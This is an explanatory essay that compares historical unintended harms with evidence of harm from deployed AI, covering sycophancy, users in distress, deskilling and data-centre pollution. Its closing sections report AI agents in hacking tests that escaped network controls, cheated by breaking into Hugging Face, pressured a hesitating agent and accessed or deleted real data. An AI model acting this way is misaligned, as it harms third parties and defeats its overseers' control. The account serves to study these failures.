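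Mao called off the killing of sparrows in March 1960, about two years after the campaign began in earnest. He was slower to accept criticism of his other policies. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in July 1959, Mao removed him from office and began purging people who agreed with Peng. The death rate peaked the next year. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates that officials and militias tortured or beat at least 2.5 million people to death, so part of the toll was deliberate. Much of the rest was reckless, because the leaders kept taking grain after they had been warned.

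### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook designed the systems that choose which posts people see to keep them using the site and so bring in advertising revenue. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that in Myanmar these systems helped spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in the years before the army attacked them in August 2017. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook contributed to abuses against Myanmar’s Rohingya* reports that the army's campaign drove more than 700,000 people across the border. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, estimated that at least 6,700 died violently in the first month. *Meta’s Toxic Algorithm ‘Substantially Contributed’ to Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar*, by Cameron and DeGeurin, cites an estimate of more than 25,000 deaths by 2022.

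Facebook's part in this is hard to measure, and nobody has a credible estimate of how many people would have survived if the site had shown posts in a different order. According to Fortune (2022), the company long presented itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused. Amnesty International replies that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" hateful posts, and notes that a UN investigation called Facebook's role "significant". Both accounts can be partly true. Soldiers did the killing, and the army misused Facebook by spreading propaganda through fake accounts, but the ranking systems could still have given that propaganda a much larger audience. The hatred did not depend on Facebook, since mobs had attacked the Rohingya in 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online.

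Researchers and activists had warned Facebook since 2013, when the company had very few staff who could read Burmese. Facebook banned the head of Myanmar's army in August 2018 and admitted that November that it had not done enough. The company could change its ranking system, but most of the refugees have not been able to go home.

### The CrowdStrike outage and NotPetya

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to help its software recognise new attacks. The update made the software check a 21st item of information when it had been given only 20, so the software tried to read memory it should not have touched. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer, and it crashed again each time it restarted.

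CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that this was under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the update did not repair these machines, and staff had to go to many of them in person, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* explains. By 29 July, the number of machines online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Researchers later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they had been monitoring, but nobody has confirmed a death.

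The NotPetya malware also spread through a software update, in June 2017, but Russian military hackers had deliberately hidden it there. The update was for a Ukrainian accounting program, and the malware then spread by itself to other computers on the same networks, irreversibly wiping their data. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers.

The White House put the damage from the NotPetya attack at more than $10 billion. The insurer Parametrix estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. That estimate omits all other companies, so the accident may have cost as much as the attack. But NotPetya did much more damage to each machine because the hackers wanted to destroy data, whereas CrowdStrike was trying to help its customers, who kept their data. NotPetya also spread beyond its target,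 Ukraine, and much of the cost fell on companies elsewhere that the hackers may never have considered.

### How the six cases compare

| Case | Aim | Estimated toll | First clear warning | Correction | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Stop engines knocking | Around a million deaths a year, very uncertain; lower IQ | 1922 | Phase-out from the 1970s to 2021 | Lead in the air, but not brain damage |
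| CFCs | Safer refrigerants | No agreed count | 1974 | Treaty in 1987 | Most of the ozone loss, by about 2066 |
| Arsenic in wells | Water with fewer germs | 24,000 to 43,000 deaths a year | 1983 in India, 1993 in Bangladesh | Well testing from about 2000, still incomplete | Exposure, but not existing disease |
| Great Leap Forward | Higher output | 16.5 to 45 million deaths, nearly 2 million of them due to killing sparrows | Before 1958, about sparrows | 1960 to 1962 | Lost harvests, within a few years |
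| Facebook in Myanmar | More use of the site | 6,700 to over 25,000 deaths, Facebook's share unknown | 2013 | 2018 | The ranking system, but not the expulsion |
| CrowdStrike | Better security | At least $5.4 billion, no confirmed deaths | None specific | 78 minutes to withdraw, 10 days to restore 99% | Almost everything |

In four of the six cases, someone gave a clear, correct warning before most of the harm occurred. Better foresight would have helped most with the wells and the CrowdStrike update. In the other cases, people with the power to act did not believe the warning or had reasons to ignore it, like the Chinese officials who foresaw the shortage of girls. Harm was corrected fastest where it was immediately obvious and the company responsible wanted it to stop.

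### Comparison with deliberate harm

| Event | Deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 70 to 85 million | 12 to 14 million |
| First World War, 1914–18 | 15 to 22 million | 3.5 to 5 million |
| The Holocaust, 1941–45 | About 6 million Jews | About 1.5 million |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | 500,000 to 800,000 | All within about 100 days |
| Terrorism worldwide, 1970–2020 | Under 500,000 | About 10,000 |
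| Great Leap Forward famine, 1959–61 | 16.5 to 45 million | 5.5 to 15 million |
| Leaded petrol, 1920s–2021 | No agreed total | Perhaps 1.2 million when use was widespread |
| Arsenic in Bangladesh | No agreed total | 24,000 to 43,000 |

The Second World War killed more people than any of the six cases. But the famine may have killed people as fast as the war did, and if UNEP's figure is about right, leaded petrol killed more people each year than terrorists have killed in half a century. Governments have carried out nearly all of the deliberate killing on this scale. No terrorist attack on record has killed even 10,000 people, so the expectation that a small group will kill a million rests on the argument that technology will change what small groups can do. The evidence on biology and hacking shows that this argument is serious, but it has little direct support from history.

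Comparing the total deaths in the two groups would be a mistake, partly because the groups overlap. Millions of the war deaths came from hunger and disease that no general had planned, including two to three million in the Bengal famine of 1943. Some of the deaths counted in China's famine were also murders.

Researchers also count the deaths in different ways. Historians work out war deaths from army records, censuses and lists of victims. For the famine, they estimate how many people would have died in normal years and subtract that from the number who did, so the result depends on what they count as normal and on how many deaths went unrecorded. For lead, researchers use a model that multiplies exposure by an estimated risk. A man who smoked and breathed lead for decades can be counted as one full death in the statistics for each. If researchers counted war deaths as generously, they would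 include veterans who died early of drink or heart disease many years after the war.

Slow harm can accumulate over decades, and it tends to kill older people. A soldier killed at 20 may lose 50 years of life, whereas someone who dies of a stroke at 75 may lose ten. Death counts can also understate slow harm, because they leave out people who survive with brain damage. In the estimate with 0.9 million deaths a year, lead takes away 22 million years of healthy life annually, or about 24 for each death.

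Totals of harm also leave out the benefits. Tube wells protected children from cholera, so their net death toll is much smaller than the toll from arsenic, and they may have saved more lives than they took. Leaded petrol is harder to defend, because alcohol blends could have served the same purpose.

The word "unintended" covers very different conduct. The people who dug wells in the 1970s were at worst careless, but Ethyl's managers kept selling after hearing detailed warnings from leading doctors, and Mao punished officials who told him the truth. The reckless cases are relevant to whether good intentions protect people from mass harm, but most of the deaths in this comparison should be left out when asking how often decent, careful people cause a catastrophe by accident.

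### Late warnings and false alarms

The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), in which experts examined who first warned of each of 14 hazards, how others responded and the consequences of the delay. A second volume (2013) added more cases, including Needleman and Gee's history of leaded petrol. Both volumes support the precautionary principle, under which governments should sometimes act against a serious danger before they have proof.

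The 2001 volume covers only cases where the warning was right, but people also warn about things that turn out to be harmless. If scientists raised 1,000 alarms, a book about 14 correct ones would look much the same whether 14 or 500 of the alarms were correct, so a government can't use the book to judge how seriously to take the next alarm.

For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to fill this gap. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. To count as one, a case had to meet two conditions: a government had taken action, and later evidence had shown with at least 67% confidence that the danger was not real. Only four passed:

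- the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976, after which the feared epidemic never came;
- warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener;
- American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs;
- extra planting of maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that governments worry too much about false alarms.

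Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised the original version of the review for calling risks "real" on poor grounds, such as a regulator's worst-case assumption or a correlation in a study. Someone who requires strong evidence to call something harmless but accepts weak evidence that it is harmful will find few false alarms. Up to 30 or so of the unsettled cases could still prove to be false alarms.

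The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. It excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, although many parents refused it. It also excludes nuclear power. Critics say that exaggerated fear of accidents led the United States to burn more fossil fuel, whose pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity. Hansen and Tickner answer that high costs did more than fear to stop new reactors, and that waste and accidents are real risks. They may be right about the United States, but the exclusion shows that a count like theirs can miss the greatest possible harm from too much caution. The swine flu vaccination programme also caused some deaths.

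People seem to have often ignored correct warnings about slow, widespread harm for decades, and nobody seems to know what share of all such warnings are correct.

### What carries over to AI

People also seem very likely to be slow to recognise harm from AI. In 1925 an official from Ohio argued that leaded petrol must be safe because 27 months of public use had produced no reported poisonings. Someone could make the same argument about a slightly too reassuring chatbot, because there would be no complaints to count.

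Researchers would also struggle to find people to compare the chatbot's users with. Robert Kehoe, the scientist the lead industry relied on, compared factory workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and fairly harmless. He later looked for a cleaner comparison in a remote Mexican village and found lead there too. It will be similarly hard to find an unaffected group when nearly everyone uses AI or lives among people who do, and people who avoid AI will differ from everyone else in other ways.

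Facebook's case suggests that companies and critics will keep arguing about causes after the harm is clear. When an AI system changes what millions of people believe or decide, politicians, criminals and old hatreds will usually contribute to any harm that follows, so each side can point to a real cause and leave out the others.

Commercial resistance to precaution applies to AI too, although not every opponent of precaution is protecting profits. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames both companies that fear short-term costs and scientists who demand very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful. Like Ethyl, AI companies hold much of the information that outsiders would need to show harm, in their case the records of how people use their products.

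The ozone treaty shows that commercial resistance can be overcome, but conditions were favourable. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont came to support limits once it expected to be able to sell substitutes. Everyone could follow the problem through a single measurement, the ozone hole over Antarctica. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch away from CFCs. A small number of companies likewise make the most advanced AI models, so governments know whom to regulate. But no comparable measurement exists for the loss of human influence, and nobody has a substitute that does what AI does without the side effects. Companies can also stop making CFCs and let those already in the air slowly break down, whereas anyone can keep a copy of a model for ever once a company has published its weights (the numbers that make it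 work).

The world was also lucky that industry used chlorine instead of bromine, which is nearly 100 times as destructive to ozone, atom for atom. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have used bromine. He thought this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, before scientists understood what was happening.

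### Where the comparison fails

None of these cases caused human extinction or came close. Most people in China survived the famine, and the population was growing again by 1962. The cases support the claim that unintended harm can kill millions, but they are no evidence that it can kill everyone. They are also poor evidence that it can't, because a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

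Some harms from AI could be harder to correct than anything in the table. Unlike lead or CFCs, an AI system may be able to make plans and resist being switched off, and companies and governments that depend on it may also oppose switching it off. In other ways, AI should be easier to correct. Nobody can remove lead from the soil of every city, but CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, and a developer that runs its model on its own computers can act as quickly once someone has noticed the fault.

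The deadliest of the six cases is better evidence about dictatorship than about technology. Chinese scientists knew what sparrows ate, and the state had grain that it could have returned to starving villages, but peasants had no way to make their rulers listen. The case is relevant to AI mainly because of Kulveit and colleagues' concern about governments that no longer need people's work. The chemical and well cases are much less informative about that concern, because the public in those cases could eventually vote, sue, publish its findings or buy something else.

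## What unintended harm has deployed AI already done?

Nobody has shown that ordinary use of AI has killed people on anything like the scale of leaded petrol or contaminated wells. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so slow harm has had little time to build up and researchers little time to find it. Apart from cases where AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computers, most of the evidence of unintended harm comes from news reports, companies' figures on their own users, a few studies and allegations in court.

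### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, mostly news stories that members of the public and experts submit. A team at MIT uses a language model to sort them. The team's earlier analysis, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, classed 51% of the incidents as intentional. Malicious actors were responsible for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025, and about three-quarters of their incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The repository now puts the intentional share at "about half", and malicious actors are still the largest group.

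These figures depend on what people notice and report, so they don't establish that deliberate harm is at least as common as accidental harm. Someone who loses their savings to a faked video of a relative knows it was a crime, but someone who sees a doctor too late because a chatbot reassured them may never connect the harm to the chatbot. For example, if there were 10,000 scams and 100,000 cases of harmful medical advice in a year, and the database received one in 100 of the scams but only one in 10,000 of the medical cases, it would contain 100 scams and 10 cases of bad advice. Intentional harm would then make up 91% of the recorded incidents, when its true share was 9%.

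Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so it's impossible to tell from the tracker which kind of harm is more common. The jump to 57% could mean that criminals are using AI more, that journalists have become more interested in deepfakes, or both.

The tracker also rates each incident's severity on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that these ratings leave out "diffuse harms that build up across many events", such as job losses. The slightly too reassuring chatbot, for example, could cause a million deaths across many incidents, none of which would be rated catastrophic.

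### One in a million

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot every week and that it does serious harm to one in a million of them:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 people a week

That is 52,000 people a year. If all of them died, the death toll would reach a million in about 19 years. A user who knew a hundred other users would probably never hear of a case.

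This calculation requires an accurate rate of harm caused by the chatbot, which is much harder to measure than the rate of harm among its users. The same calculation applies to benefits. If the chatbot also saved two lives for every million weekly users, it would prevent 52,000 more deaths a year than it caused.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

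In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the training process scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that these ratings and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

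A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal scores an honest answer at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while users score them at 5 and 9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest answer: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattering answer: 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 6 + 3*w*

Training favors the honest answer as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, it pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company wants this.

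The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, which isn't surprising because user approval was part of the training. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

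By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other early signs had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

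The episode is good evidence that training on approval can produce a harmful side effect and that a company can miss it. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm followed, because OpenAI described the model's behavior but did not estimate how many people acted on its advice. The quick reversal also kept it far from a catastrophe. OpenAI could react within days because the flattery was so crude that users complained. A milder version that pleased users and made few suspicious might have stayed in use for years.

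### Users in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress when they use ChatGPT. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
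| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the numbers don't add up to a total.

These figures show how many people in distress may be using ChatGPT, but not that it made any of them ill. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many in crisis. Some may turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble, and it may help them.

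The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 as possibly psychotic or manic, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 users.

OpenAI's tests of how its models responded are more worrying than the prevalence figures. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about severe mental health problems, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and an updated version did so 92% of the time. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so failures in everyday use must be much rarer. It also wrote the standard, and the clinicians who rated the answers agreed only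 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the August model handled many of the hardest conversations badly while hundreds of millions of people had access to it.

OpenAI's figures can't show whether a chatbot causes psychosis or suicide, because they include no comparison between similar people who did and didn't use it, or who used versions that behaved differently.

### What the lawsuits allege

People who believe ChatGPT caused such harm have gone to court. In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California concerning six adults and one teenager claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Sentinel Colorado.

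Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Some of these claims describe side effects, but using ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting would be misuse.

OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) adds that, by the company's figures, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or other practical purposes. Even if correct, these figures don't address the complaint, because a low average is compatible with a small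 number of teenagers talking to ChatGPT for hours every night, and the lawsuits are about people like them.

These are still allegations. Chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote to someone, but not what that person would have done without it. The state cases may not settle that question either, because they rely on consumer protection law and much of the argument will be about whether OpenAI misled its customers.

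Even if every allegation in these cases is true, the known victims number far fewer than a million. About 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. To cause a million deaths in ten years, chatbots would have to raise that number by about 14%, which governments would probably notice. Governments could easily miss a rise of 1%, or about 7,000 deaths a year, which would be terrible but would take more than 140 years to add up to a million.

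### When users let a chatbot decide

Most people who get bad advice from a chatbot are not in a crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for less obvious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic during the study, and the other two researchers had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

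They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into valuing the economy over nature when they otherwise wouldn't. Or it could write a public comment for them that doesn't reflect what they think.

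A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. AI models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". For false beliefs, "severe" meant Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. The models also checked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting sending a message Claude had written.

| Type of disempowerment | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
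|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions against the user's values | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Some users came to believe police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and confronted people or ended relationships because of it. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to create false beliefs.

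The percentages are rough. The AI ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" rating counted as a match for "severe". The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation and would have missed anyone who regretted something later and didn't tell Claude, so actual harm could be more common than the table suggests. But a user who already believed in a conspiracy before the chat might have acted on the belief anyway.

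Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also gave higher ratings when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief, and lower ratings when they had done something they regretted. So user ratings seem to be a useful warning when people notice the harm, but misleading when they don't. This weakness in user ratings helped produce the GPT-4o update.

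The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The study's data don't show whether this happened because Claude changed, its users became more willing to confide in it, or different people started leaving ratings.

These harms fall far short of humanity losing its influence. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the two could be connected if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, even when the AI shifts their work away from what they value. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, the highest rate of any topic, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. The harm the researchers found is mostly in people's private lives, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about economies and governments.

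### Doctors who got used to AI

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone with satellite navigation has little need to find their way by the stars. But a doctor may still need the skill to do a task that AI usually handles, for example when the software fails.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three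 months after, on the days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The drop may have causes other than AI, though many people read it as proof that AI makes doctors worse. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies at the clinics had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had mentioned the increase themselves. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

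With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Deskilling could explain the drop if the doctors had become less careful and the software only partly made up for it. A change in patients or workload would explain the drop just as well, because it would lower both figures. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

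Critics also questioned how bad such a drop would be. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may focus more on other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI, and they recommend regular practice with the software off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

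The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians. A later Norwegian trial tested this more carefully. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

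| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it, but the trial was too small to rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a drop to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial also used different software and counted polyps instead of adenomas. After both studies, deskilling remains plausible but unproven.

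Suppose that the Polish drop was real and entirely due to AI, and that one in 20 of the patients whose adenomas the doctors missed would later get cancer because of it. A million colonoscopies without AI would then lead to

1,000,000 × 6% × 5% = 3,000

extra cancers. That is serious, but many of those patients would survive, and it would happen only where doctors had got used to AI and then worked without it. Lost skills would matter more in a correlated failure, when the software stopped working in many hospitals at once.

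### Air pollution from data centres

AI can also harm people who never use it. The coal and gas power stations that supply data centres, and the diesel generators that data centres keep for emergencies, release fine particles and other pollutants that cause heart and lung disease. Researchers have to estimate how many people this kills because nobody can identify the individual victims.

The best-known estimate is in *The Unpaid Toll*, which Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues published in 2024. They calculated that by 2030, American data centres could cause up to about 1,300 early deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year, with health costs of more than $20 billion. In simplified form, the calculation for deaths is

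deaths = electricity used × pollution per unit of electricity × exposure per unit of pollution × deaths per unit of exposure

The first two numbers depend on forecasts of how fast data centres will grow and how clean their power will be. The other two come from a US Environmental Protection Agency model that estimates where pollution goes and how many people it makes ill. Multiplying the four numbers gives the toll, so if two of them are really half of what the researchers assumed, the true toll is about 325 deaths, not 1,300. The toll could also be higher if companies build more data centres or use dirtier power than the researchers expected.

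Most of the $20 billion is the value the researchers assigned to the deaths, not hospital bills. At $10 million each, 1,300 deaths come to $13 billion.

The estimate also covers all data centres, including those that store photos and stream films. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could account for about 70% of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2030. If the American share were the same, AI would be responsible for about 900 of the 1,300 deaths. These figures exclude deaths from climate change, to which the same power stations contribute.

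At 1,300 deaths a year, the pollution would take almost 800 years to kill a million people. Even at ten times that rate, it would take 77 years. But at $20 billion a year, its cost would reach $100 billion in five years. That is the financial threshold for a catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts. The same pollution can therefore count as a catastrophe much sooner when measured by cost than by deaths.

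## What happens when a dangerous capability causes harm by accident?

A chatbot that flatters its users can do harm without any ability that a terrorist would want, but other accidents involve such an ability. The hackers behind NotPetya built malware to attack Ukraine, and it also damaged companies in many other countries. Cases like this belong in both categories, because a designed capability did the damage and some or all of the harm was a side effect. Accidents with dangerous germs followed the same pattern long before AI.

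### Anthrax in 1979 and influenza in 1977

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory on the day of the release. Farm animals had died further along the same line, and infected meat would not have caused illness in a pattern that followed the wind.

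Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. The Soviet Union was developing anthrax as a weapon, in breach of a treaty it had signed, but it did not intend to kill people in one of its own cities. Anyone who asked only whether it would use anthrax against an enemy would have missed the danger of an accidental release. The outbreak stayed fairly small partly because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person.

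The H1N1 type of influenza disappeared in 1957 and returned in 1977, first in China and then in the Soviet Union. Flu viruses normally change from year to year, but the 1977 strain was almost identical to strains from around 1950, as if someone had kept it in a freezer. It mostly infected people under about 25, because older people had met H1N1 before 1957 and still had some immunity. A widely quoted estimate is 700,000 deaths, although any global count of flu deaths is rough.

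Scientists still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory. The World Health Organization rejected that explanation in 1978, but it relied on assurances from the laboratories concerned. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial was more likely, partly because the first outbreaks appeared in several parts of China at about the same time. A Chinese virologist had also reportedly told an American colleague that the virus came from trials on military recruits. If a vaccine trial was the cause, the people who restarted the spread of H1N1 were trying to protect others from it. The swine flu scare of 1976, one of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms, may have prompted the trial.

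### The Hugging Face incident

AI companies take a similar risk when they test how well their models can hack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products (OpenAI, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and left notes for each other in a shared system. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied to a public page.

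OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test would also check how they found it, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because of this. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

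Some agents refused to take part because they considered it unethical. One agent hesitated, then went ahead after another wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline. Vaid's experiments show a similar influence on a smaller scale, with agents cheating far more often after seeing a teammate get away with it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to the agents but decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal system, which the security team repaired, and testing resumed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off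 on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, and the company connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI then locked away the model that had done most of the damage and paused some of its training. It now requires automated monitors to check its most capable models' written reasoning during tests and training that involve tools. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

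### Research tasks and a false murder tip

Unlike the Hugging Face agents, which were supposed to be hacking something, the agents on government websites appear to have had much more ordinary work. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found records of more than 200,000 requests that agents sent to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. The agents seem to have been answering a test question about school counsellors and bullying. The requests included a crude hacking attempt, which failed. Agents also tried to hack Canada's national archives while looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

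Cable and colleagues, several of whom work at the research lab Transluce, only tentatively attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI's agents. They found no case of agents reaching non-public information. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the Department of Education saw no effect on its website. OpenAI separately disclosed that its agents had used public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It was still reviewing its agents' activity and notifying organisations the agents might have affected.

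In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four more serious incidents, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database.

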